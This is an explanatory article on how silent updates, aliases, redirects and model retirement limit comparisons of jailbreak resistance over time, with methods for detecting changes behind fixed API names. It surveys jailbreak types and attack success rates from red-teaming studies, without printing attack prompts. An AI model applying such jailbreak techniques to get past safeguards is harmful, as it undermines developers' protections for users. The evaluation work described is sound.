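# How silent model updates and model retirement limit comparisons of jailbreak resistance over time

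## Comparing jailbreak resistance across model generations

A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI model produce content that its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. The models are mostly large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language. Some jailbreaks present the request as role-play or fiction, some translate or encode it, and some use a second language model to rewrite it repeatedly until a version gets through. Developers then train against the attacks they know about and add filters, and attackers look for new attacks. After several years of this, a natural question is whether newer models are harder to jailbreak than older ones.

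Comparing jailbreak resistance across model generations requires testing old and new models against the same attacks, so testers need access to both. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine the model's output, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and keep a copy. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and answers requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the developer's servers and receive a reply. Requests for a named model go to an address called an endpoint. Testers who use an endpoint have no copy of the model, and the developer decides what runs there and for how long.

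Someone who attacks a closed model attacks the whole served system, including its weights, filters, hidden instructions and settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, and gives content filters as an example of what a developer might add. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven closed models from four companies and notes that providers usually add defences beyond the model's own safety training. So when fewer jailbreaks succeed, the cause may be a new filter in front of an unchanged model.

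### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report jailbreak resistance as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. If an attack gets harmful answers to 20 of 50 harmful requests, the rate is 40%. A lower rate means a more resistant model. A judge, which can be a person, a list of telltale phrases, or another language model, decides which answers count as harmful.

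The rate looks like a property of the model, but it moves a good deal when the model stays the same. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common counting rule, under which a request counts as a success if any one of up to K answers satisfies the judge. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

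1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1%, one try gives a 1% chance of success and 90 tries give about 60%. Nothing about the model has changed.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages that models have had little training on, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tested them on three models. The attack scored 96.0% when the judge was a keyword list that checked only for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when it was a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers that the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps anyone carry it out.

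Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions for meaningfully comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and they must estimate them accurately (measurement validity). They liken some comparisons in jailbreak research to a drug trial that sets two-year survival under the new drug against three-year survival under the old one, which nobody would accept. In one comparison they examine, an attack that scored 89% beat one that scored 31%, but it had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the other had only one.

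### The grid of models and attacks

Comparisons across years are also difficult because the attacks change along with the models. In an invented example, a model released in 2024 scored 40% under the attacks of its day, and its successor scores 45% in 2026 under stronger ones. There are four rates to know, one for each model under each set of attacks.

| | Attacks of 2024 | Attacks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
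| Model of 2024 | 40% (on record) | unknown |
| Model of 2026 | 15% (anyone can test it) | 45% (on record) |

A reader who lines up the published figures sees 40% and then 45%, and concludes that models have become slightly easier to jailbreak. But that comparison runs along the diagonal of the grid, where the model and the attacks change together. Write x for the rate that the 2024 model would show under the 2026 attacks. The published difference then splits in two:

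45 − 40 = (45 − x) + (x − 40).

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model while the attacks stay at their 2026 strength. The second is the effect of the stronger attacks on the old model. The published figures would be the same whether x is 70 or 42. If x is 70, the new model is 25 points more robust than the old one, but the stronger attacks hide the improvement. If x is 42, the new model is 3 points less robust.

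The 2024 column doesn't settle the matter either, because the new model's developer has had two years to study the old attacks. The column is easy to fill, since those attacks are on record and the new model is available, and in the example it shows a drop from 40% to 15%. Timm and colleagues rebuilt public jailbreaks in new forms for their own tests because they expected verbatim copies to work less well, since providers had patched the ones that circulate widely. The 15% rate may therefore reflect either general resistance or familiarity with one set of old prompts.

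There is some evidence that familiarity does not fully explain newer models' better results. *SoK* (2026), an evaluation with more than 48,000 attack attempts, addressed the related concern that newer models do well because their training data included HarmBench, a public jailbreak benchmark. The researchers trained older models on HarmBench to give them the same advantage, and attacks on the newer models still generally had a lower average success rate. This is a good control, but researchers can run it only on older models that are still available for further training.

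Comparing jailbreak resistance across generations requires testing older models against current attacks, and a few studies have done this. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families, using the same judge throughout, and presented the results with models in order of release and attacks in order of publication. Attack success rates fell overall as the models got newer, most clearly within a single family. This is the right design for the question, and it was possible because all 12 models were still available during testing.

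Even a full grid can be misread. Huang and colleagues found that jailbreaks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models could not follow a complicated jailbreak and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. An old model may fail under a sophisticated new attack for the same reason. In the invented example, x could then be below 40, and the old model would look robust when it only lacked the capability to produce a harmful answer.

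MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, provides a real counterpart to the 40% and 45%. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% across eight open-weight models, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. An earlier release of the benchmark had reported an increase of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the difference as large progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all differ between the two releases. Much of the apparent progress may be due to which models they tested. The average increase among the three smaller models was about 21 points, close to the earlier figure, while three of the five large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

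The missing cell also occurs within a single study. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with attacks written by an uncensored open-weight model. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together, then tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a new attacker model because the original was no longer the strongest available. The harmful requests, the attack methods and the final panel of five judge models stayed the same. On the two methods used against all three models, the success rates were 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, out of 15,652 attempts on each.

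Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the jailbreak rate under one-shot persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, while the rate under a search through many rewritten prompts rose only from 5.02% to 8.75%. Franco attributes this uneven rise to a less resistant model, arguing that a stronger attacker should have raised the rates about evenly across methods. This argument is weaker than it looks because a stronger attacker might well gain more from persuasion. One-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single message, while a search gives a poor writer several chances to improve.

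On child-safety requests, the rate under search fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. A stronger attacker should not make its target safer, so this shows that the models differ, though not that the newer one is weaker overall. Franco defends only the direction of the change and leaves its size open. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this, and no outside tester will be able to if Anthropic withdraws the model first.

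### Successive models and single names

Besides comparing a model with its successor, a tester can send the same requests to the same model name month after month and watch for change. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) makes both kinds of comparison and distinguishes "upgrades" from "updates". An upgrade is the step from one version to the next, while an update is a smaller change within a version whose name stays the same.

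The natural unit for comparing upgrades is the snapshot, a fixed version of a model that usually has a date in its name. Timm and colleagues recently compared two versions of Grok while this was still possible. They tested Grok 4.3 at the end of June 2026 and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later, using the same pool of attacks. They counted "universal" jailbreaks, which worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of misuse. Among the attacks assembled by an expert, ten were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. Because both versions faced the same attacks, the result can be read as a difference between the systems as served.

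Tests that track a single model name may cover more than one model, because the name may be an alias that the provider can point to a different snapshot. The name "gpt-3.5-turbo" pointed to the June 2023 snapshot until 16 February 2024, and then to the January 2024 snapshot. Any series of scores under that name that crosses that date describes two models. Liu and colleagues were running weekly tests at the time, though of misclassified text rather than jailbreaks. OpenAI emails users about updates, but Liu and colleagues report that some come without notice.

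Silent updates, safety patches and model retirement hinder these comparisons. A silent update is a change the provider makes to the served system without telling users or changing the model name. A safety patch is a change the provider makes to stop a known attack or a class of harmful answers. A model's retirement is the date the provider stops serving it.

Silent updates cause the most trouble when a tester tracks one model name over time. The tester may see the jailbreak rate change but cannot tell what changed in the system, or when. If a test takes several weeks, its early and late answers may come from different systems. Silent updates also make comparisons of successive models less reliable when a tester reuses an old score, because the model name may no longer refer to the system that produced it.

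Safety patches distort both kinds of comparison. A tester who repeatedly runs a fixed set of attacks against one model name will see the attack success rate drop after a patch, but cannot tell whether the provider has improved resistance in general or only blocked those prompts. In comparisons of successive models, patches can make progress look smaller than it was. A tester who returns to the 2024 model in 2026 to fill in a missing result may find it still available but since patched. The measured rate will then be lower than it would have been at release, which understates the improvement between generations.

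When a tester tracks a single model name over time, retirement ends the series but leaves the earlier scores usable. Retirement does much more damage to comparisons between successive models, because the old model can never be tested against newer attacks and its missing scores can at best be estimated. Testers cannot prevent this by planning carefully, since the attacks of 2026 did not exist while the old model was available.

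A downloaded open-weight model is safe from all three. But many researchers run open-weight models through a hosting company, so they still depend on an endpoint. Maple and colleagues selected ten such models for their benchmark but ended up with eight, because the host, Together AI, changed its offering shortly afterward.

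## What counts as the same model

A tester who reports that "the same model" scored 40% in March and 25% in October could mean three things. The tester may have requested the model by the same name both times, such as "gemini-2.5-pro". The same weights may have produced both sets of answers. Or the whole served system, meaning the weights and everything around them, may have been the same on both dates.

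Having the same served system is the strictest condition, because the system includes the weights. Having the same name is the loosest, and it guarantees neither the same weights nor the same served system. Different names can also refer to the same model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's public list of current and withdrawn models, gives "claude-opus-4-5" and "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" as two names for one model, so two researchers could test the same model and report different names.

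### The layers of a served system

*Version Drift*, an essay in the newsletter tairc, describes what an evaluator tests as a configuration, which includes the model release, interface, instructions, generation settings, tools, safety filters and the software that processes the output. The essay has no measurements of how much each part affects jailbreaks, but each part works in a way that could change an attack success rate.

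Further training changes a model's weights and therefore which requests it refuses. This can happen even when the developer is training for something else, such as better coding, so the refusal rate can rise or fall.

A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before the user's text. If a provider adds a line telling the model to decline detailed questions about pathogens, the jailbreak success rate for those requests will probably fall even though the weights stay the same. Testers who use an API can usually write their own system prompt, but a consumer app comes with the provider's. Results reported under the same brand name can therefore come from different setups. tairc points out that one evaluator may have called a dated snapshot with fixed instructions while another used a chat app that the provider updates continuously.

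Sampling settings control how randomly a model chooses each word. More randomness makes the answers to a repeated request more varied, which helps an attacker who needs only one attempt to succeed. Many recent models also have a thinking level, which sets how much they reason before answering. More reasoning might help a model recognise a disguised request, or help it follow a complicated jailbreak that it would otherwise have failed to follow. Many testers keep the default settings, which can differ between models. According to Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026), the default thinking level is high on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and was medium on Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tester who compares the two at their defaults therefore changes both the model and the thinking level.

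The serving software, which runs the weights on the provider's machines, sets the numerical precision of the calculation. Precision can change whether the model refuses or answers when the two are about equally likely. The software may also cut an answer off at a length limit, and a judge that looks for complete instructions would then count the jailbreak as failed. Tools such as web search can make a jailbreak more likely to be judged successful by supplying details that the model lacks.

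Filters are easier to put into numbers. Suppose the model itself gives a harmful answer to a share m of the test requests, and a filter blocks a share f of those answers. The rate that an outside tester sees is

m(1 − f).

If a model gives harmful answers to 40% of requests and a filter blocks three quarters of those answers, the tester sees harmful answers to 10% of requests. An unfiltered model that gives harmful answers to 10% of requests would look the same to the tester.

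Routing means that a provider sends some requests to a different model. If jailbreaks succeed 30% of the time on the main model and 10% of the time on the second, sending half the requests to each lowers the measured success rate from 30% to 20%, although neither model has changed. A provider could also route by content and send only suspicious requests to the more cautious model. Because a jailbreak test consists almost entirely of suspicious requests, it might then measure mostly the second model.

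tairc calls a change in the weights "model drift" and a change in the surrounding instructions, settings or moderation "configuration drift".

### Snapshots, aliases and redirects

Providers offer snapshots so that customers can stay on one version while newer ones come out. OpenAI puts the release date in the snapshot's name. oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）* is a Japanese table of retirement dates compiled from the providers' own pages. It pairs the snapshot "gpt-5-2025-08-07" with the plain name "gpt-5" and gives both the same last day, 11 December 2026.

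A date in a model's name is a useful but unreliable sign that it is a snapshot. Anthropic's recent models, such as "claude-fable-5-2", have no date in their names. Anthropic defines a "legacy" model as one that will no longer receive updates, which suggests that active models may receive some, though the definition does not specify what kind.

Google has gone further and changed what a dated name refers to. According to its Gemini API release notes (Google, 2026), it released "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" on 4 April 2025. From 6 May, requests for that name went to the preview dated 05-06, and by 26 June they went to the stable version, "gemini-2.5-pro". A researcher who used the dated name throughout, believing that the date fixed the version, would have tested three versions in twelve weeks.

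When a provider offers an alias, it says in advance that the model behind the name will change. Google Cloud, Google's platform for business customers, defines an "auto-updated alias" as a name that always points to the latest stable model. In its table of aliases from May 2026, "gemini-2.0-flash" points to "gemini-2.0-flash-001", so a tester who wanted a fixed version could ask for the longer name. But "gemini-2.5-pro" points to "gemini-2.5-pro", so readers of a published result can't tell whether the researcher meant the alias or the fixed version.

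A redirect sends requests for a withdrawn model to another model, so a customer who chose a particular version gets a different one under the old name. For a researcher this is worse than a moving alias, since a name like "gemini-flash-latest" at least shows that the model can change.

### Google's redirects in 2026

Google moved aliases and redirected model names several times in 2026. Google's release notes cover the changes up to October, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's later notices, covers those in December.

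| Date | Name in the request | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | gemini-pro-latest | gemini-3-pro-preview |
| 21 January | gemini-flash-latest | gemini-3-flash-preview |
| 9 March | gemini-3-pro-preview | gemini-3.1-pro-preview |
| 19 May | gemini-flash-latest | gemini-3.5-flash |
| By 8 October | gemini-3.5-flash | gemini-3.6-flash |
| By 8 October | gemini-3.7-flash | gemini-3.8-flash |
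| 1 December | gemini-2.5-pro | gemini-3.8-flash |
| 1 December | gemini-2.5-flash | gemini-3.5-flash-lite |

Copies and reports of Google's notices support the December redirects well. Releasebot has the 2 November announcement and a 1 December notice that describes the routing as in effect. oaoage, which checked Google's deprecations page on 29 November, gives the same date and replacements. These sources are evidence of what Google announced, and a test of the endpoint would be stronger evidence of the redirects.

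Some of these changes came quickly. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August with an introductory price meant to last through December, but eight weeks later the model's name pointed to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 18 September, Google wrote that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available through the API until further notice. Just over six weeks later, it announced that it was deprecating 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October, and according to Releasebot, its name will point to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December.

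The redirect of "gemini-2.5-pro" also changes the product line from Pro to Flash. Google sells Pro models as its more capable line and Flash models as its faster and cheaper one. A tester who used the name before and after 1 December would have compared an older Pro model with a newer Flash model, so any change in the score could reflect the difference in generation, the difference in product line, or both.

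Release notes don't always show which model answered a request. According to Google's documentation, as tairc reports it, a new release replaces the model behind a "latest" alias. Google released Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between July and September, but its notes record no change to "gemini-flash-latest" after 19 May. By mid-October the alias may have pointed to 3.8 Flash, following the general rule, or it may still have pointed to 3.5 Flash, whose requests Google was by then sending to 3.6 Flash.

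Google's use of "shut down" can mislead researchers about which model they are testing. *Gemini 弃用*, a late-2025 Chinese version of Google's deprecations page, states that nobody can use a model's endpoint after the model has shut down. In February 2026, Google announced, without mentioning a redirect, that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would shut down on 9 March. That day, it reported the shutdown and said the name now pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A researcher relying on the earlier definition would have expected an error and could have taken a normal answer as proof that the old model was still running.

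Google published each of these changes, so none was a silent update, but a researcher who reads only the model name in a script or a results table would miss them all. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that a reroute is worse for customers than a shutdown, which produces an obvious error on the first day. After a reroute, the server still returns the code for a successful request. The researcher may notice a different price on the bill, or get an error if the script uses a setting that the new model rejects. A script that sends plain text with default settings could run for months without any sign of the change.

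Redirects can also spoil a comparison between successive models. Suppose that in April 2026 a tester wanted to measure how well Gemini 3 Pro resisted that month's attacks, and sent them to "gemini-3-pro-preview". The requests would have been redirected to Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the tester then ran the same attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro under its own name, the two scores would be nearly equal, and the tester might conclude that Google had made no progress. In the earlier invented example of a 2024 model and a 2026 model, the equivalent mistake would be to record x as 45, the newer model's score, regardless of the older model's actual rate.

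Anthropic handles withdrawn models differently. It states that requests for a retired model fail and that its main API returns a "not found" error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on 30 November 2026, one day before the redirect of "gemini-2.5-pro". A weekly jailbreak test that covered both models would have stopped with an error on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it would have continued on "gemini-2.5-pro" and recorded results from the wrong model.

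Google itself handles retired models in different ways. Google Cloud states that a request for a retired model on its platform also typically returns a "not found" error. The 2026 redirects belong to the Gemini API, which Google runs separately for developers. Even there, Google doesn't redirect every withdrawn model. When it shut down the Gemini 2.0 Flash models on 1 June, it told customers in its notes which newer models to use and did not mention a redirect.

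### Hard cases

When a provider puts a new filter on unchanged weights, whether the result counts as the same model depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester who wants to know whether the public can get dangerous instructions from the service should treat it as a new system, because the filter changes the answer. If the question is whether safety training has improved, it should be treated as the old model, and the drop in attack success rate caused by the filter should not count as progress in training.

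Providers sometimes give a variant its own name, which makes it easier to distinguish from the original model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list "gemini-4-argon-cyber-permissive", a version of Gemini 4 Argon for defensive cybersecurity that only approved customers can use. Testers can't tell from the name whether the weights differ or only the safeguards, but they can see that a score for ordinary Argon may not apply to the permissive version. If Google had loosened the safeguards for approved customers under the ordinary name, two testers could have got very different scores from "gemini-4-argon" without knowing why.

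When a provider moves an existing name to new weights, the name refers to a different model, but the new weights may not be the only cause of a change in scores. On 24 September 2024, Google both moved "gemini-1.5-pro-latest" to a new version of the model and released a "civic integrity" safety filter for the Gemini API. If a tester had seen fewer successful jailbreaks on election topics the following week, the new weights, the filter or both could have been responsible. The tester could have separated the two effects by requesting the old and new snapshots by their full names and running them side by side after the filter's release.

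**Weights rounded to lower precision.** Developers commonly release a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. To save memory, a hosting company may round them to 8 bits or to 4 bits, which can distinguish only 16 values. Strictly speaking, the rounded weights are different numbers, but they come from the same checkpoint and most people would call them the same model.

For jailbreak tests, it is safer to count versions of a model that differ in numerical rounding as different served systems. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities that rounding shifts slightly. This makes no difference on most requests, but a jailbreak aims to bring a model to the point where refusing and complying are about equally likely. There, a small shift can change the first words of the answer and everything after them. Repeated tries magnify the effect. If rounding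 raises the chance of success on each try from 1% to 1.5%, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries rises from about 60% to about 74%. Rounding could equally well lower the chance, so a tester can't correct for it without running both versions.

A snapshot offered on two cloud platforms has the same name and probably the same weights, but the served systems can differ. Firerun reports that Gemini 4 Hydrogen offers an extra-high thinking level through the Gemini API that developers can't yet select through Firebase AI Logic, Google's toolkit for building the model into apps. Two testers who each chose the highest level on their platform would be running the model at different thinking levels.

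Platforms also withdraw models on different dates. Anthropic warns that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules for Claude models. Dates also differ between Google's own platforms. In a forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer found no shutdown date for that model on the Gemini API but a date of 20 October 2026 on Google's business platform, and asked whether the documentation was wrong. The documentation was probably right, since Firebase announced in a notice last updated on 9 October that Gemini 2.5 models on the business platform would shut down that month, while a December notice reproduced by Releasebot said that 2.5 Flash-Lite was still available through the Gemini API.

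Under the two schedules, a request for "gemini-2.5-pro" sent to the business platform in December should fail, while the same request sent to the Gemini API gets an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a paper gives the model name but not the platform, readers who try to repeat the test cannot tell which result to expect.

### The identity that each claim needs

Jailbreak claims differ in what has to stay the same for them to be true.

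| Claim | Identity it needs |
|---|---|
| People who request this name get fewer harmful answers than they did last year | The same name on the same platform |
| The company's new model, as sold, resists jailbreaks better than its old one did at release | Two served systems, with the old one unchanged since its release |
| The new model's training made it more resistant | Known weights for both models, with the same filters, instructions and settings around them |
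| A new filter caused the drop | The same weights and settings before and after, with only the filter changed |

The claim about people who request a model by name is the easiest to support, because redirects and new filters are part of what those people experience. It applies to customers of "gemini-flash-latest" whichever model the name points to, so it doesn't support a conclusion about any particular model.

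Most readers who ask whether newer models are safer want a comparison of the models as sold. An outside tester can make this comparison by running the same attacks on each system close to its release date, as Timm and colleagues did with Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The result can't show how much of the difference came from the weights, and a later test of "Grok 4.3" would need new evidence that the system had not changed.

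Testers need access to a system's components to attribute a change in jailbreak resistance to training or to a single filter. The developer has this access, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware and can switch the filters on and off. Outside testers of a closed model usually don't, so they should describe a lower attack success rate as a change in the system unless the provider has documented the cause.

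Test results are more useful to later researchers when testers record more than the model name. tairc recommends publishing the exact identifier, whether it was fixed or an alias, the version it pointed to if the platform reveals it, the instructions and settings, and the date. Testers should also record the platform, given the differences between Google's two platforms. Later readers can then check the provider's notices to see whether an announced redirect took effect between two tests.

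## Detecting a silent change behind a fixed name

Google announced its 2026 redirects, but providers don't announce silent updates, so an outside tester can only look for signs of them in the model's output. *Silent Updates* (2026), a paper on how well providers disclose changes to deployed models, warns that customers may not get the model named in compliance documents, which weakens the link between published evaluations and deployed systems. Several research groups have developed statistical tests that outsiders can run to check whether the output behind a fixed name has changed.

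### The hypothesis test

The tester starts by assuming that nothing has changed, then asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, write θ₀ for the model's parameters on a first date and θ₁ for its parameters on a later one. The two hypotheses are

H₀: θ₀ = θ₁ (the model has not changed)

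H₁: θ₀ ≠ θ₁ (the model has changed).

An outsider can see only the model's answers, not its weights. The tester therefore compares a sample of answers from the first date, called the reference sample, with a later sample, and rejects H₀ if the two differ by more than chance would explain. New instructions, software or hardware can also shift the answers, so a rejection means that some part of the served system has changed, not necessarily the weights.

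A model's answers can differ by chance even when the model hasn't changed. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and answers can vary even when the tester turns that randomness off. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, explain that providers process requests in batches and spread them over different machines, and both can slightly alter the calculation. Two different answers to the same question are therefore not evidence of an update, so the tester needs repeated samples and a rule that makes both false alarms and missed changes rare.

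Frequent testing produces many false alarms. If the model hasn't changed, a tester using the usual 5% significance level will still reject H₀ in about one test out of twenty. Running a separate test every hour would therefore produce about 440 false alarms a year.

### Tracking the log-probabilities of one token

Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to watch for changes. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities. After collecting several replies on each date, they average the log-probability of each token and compute

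S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where n is the number of different tokens in the replies, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i on the two dates. If only two tokens appeared, with averages of −0.5 and −1.2 in March and −0.6 and −1.0 in April, S would be (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. APIs return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token can be missing from some replies. The researchers then fill in the lowest value from that reply, because the missing one can't be higher.

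To judge whether S is large, they use a permutation test. They pool the replies from both dates, split them at random into two equal groups, compute S again, and repeat this many times. If nothing has changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the real S should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one. If it is below 5%, they reject H₀.

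In tests by Chauvin and colleagues, log-probability tracking could detect a single training step on a single example. They made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models by training them further, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They scored each detection method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a changed model above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, repeating a 100-question algebra test scored 0.878, and comparing samples of longer text scored 0.670. Log-probability tracking did worse on LoRA, a form of further training that changes the weights much less. Its lead over the algebra test is within the margin of error, but it costs far less. At the prices the researchers used for GPT-4.1, hourly sampling would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with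 the longer texts. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten replies for one side of a comparison takes ten hours.

The main drawback is that most APIs don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues checked the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, and got log-probabilities from 164 of the 710 that responded. Providers can also restrict access without warning. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting one-token requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

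### Watching for broken ties

Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), the token-only method from 2026, works without log-probabilities. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

Ties are useful because of how the temperature setting works. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its top choice. If two tokens have scores z₁ and z₂ and the temperature is τ, the model picks the first token with probability

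1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/τ)).

When the scores are equal, this probability is 50% at any temperature. If an update then raises z₁ by 0.05, the probability rises to 51.2% at a temperature of 1, and a tester would need tens of thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and a handful of samples is enough. If the first token had already been well ahead, the model would have picked it almost every time before and after the update, and the tester would have learned nothing. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal available to the best possible test disappears where one token leads and grows without limit where tokens tie for the lead, for almost any direction in which the parameters might move.

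To find border inputs, the researchers send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one first token. They then sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. To check for a change later, they sample each prompt only three more times.

In the simplest version of the test, they reject H₀ if a token turns up in one sample and not in the other. With k tied tokens, n₁ reference samples and n₂ later samples, the probability of a false alarm is at most

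k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

For two tied tokens, 50 reference samples and three later ones, this comes to 25%, since three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time. Such a rule would be useless for daily monitoring with one prompt. The researchers instead measured the total variation distance between the two samples and averaged it over the prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 0.5 when one sample is split evenly between two tokens and the other contains only one of them. For live endpoints, they counted a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

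Hourly monitoring with this method would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. On altered open-weight models, it reached an AUC of 0.90. The best competing method that uses only text reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. When the alteration was a single training step, this method's AUC was 0.87.

The researchers also monitored 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the host, Together AI. On 29 January 2026, Together AI had redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin acknowledges in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that this change was public, so it was not a silent update. It is still useful evidence for the method, which detected a real change with a known date and cause.

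Coverage is limited for the models that jailbreak testers care about most. When searching for endpoints to monitor, the researchers found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API, but none for the same model on Amazon Bedrock after almost 15,000 requests, and none for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They later found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints, but that search left out expensive ones. The method also fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token.

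### Comparing samples of text

A tester can also compare ordinary answers in bulk. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) asked models for thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured simple features of each text, such as word count, emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of each feature between two samples.

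For word count, let F₁(x) be the share of texts in the first sample with at most x words, and F₂(x) the same share in the second. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

If 40% of the March texts and 55% of the April texts have at most 200 words, D is at least 0.15. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same source. Testing many features makes a false alarm more likely, so Dima and colleagues also tried dividing the 5% threshold by the number of features. With ten features, the p-value for each would have to fall below 0.5% to count as evidence of a change.

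They measured sensitivity by mixing texts from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, with texts from its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. When the successor's share differed by 3 percentage points between two samples of 11,000 texts, the word-count test told them apart 97% of the time. When the share differed by 2 points, the test never succeeded with 11,000 texts per sample but succeeded 84% of the time with 22,000. These figures probably overstate how well the test would detect other updates, because the successor's texts were more than two and a half times as long as the older model's. A safety update that doesn't change the length of ordinary answers would be much harder to detect this way.

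The method is also expensive. At the successor's average length and the same GPT-4.1 prices as before, 11,000 texts would cost roughly $37 per date. But the method works on plain text, which every API returns and many researchers already save.

### Suspected changes on 189 endpoints

Log-probability tracking is cheap enough to use on a large scale. Chauvin and colleagues used it to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers, sending hourly queries for more than four months in 2025 and collecting over 1.7 million responses. Some endpoints were available for only part of the period, and the average endpoint contributed a little under three months of data.

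Each hour, they computed S between the latest 24 replies and the 24 before them. They counted a suspected change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities have typically moved by a factor of about 2.7, so this strict rule would have missed many of the small changes that the method can detect in the laboratory. The count is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though nobody outside the providers knows the true number.

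Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, so this share doesn't show that closed models rarely change. The paper gives totals by provider, not by type of model. In the table, OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure count as closed and the other seven as open-weight, which produces the same total of 34 changes for open-weight models.

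| Provider | Endpoints | Years of tracking, all endpoints together | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All open-weight | 152 | 31.5 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
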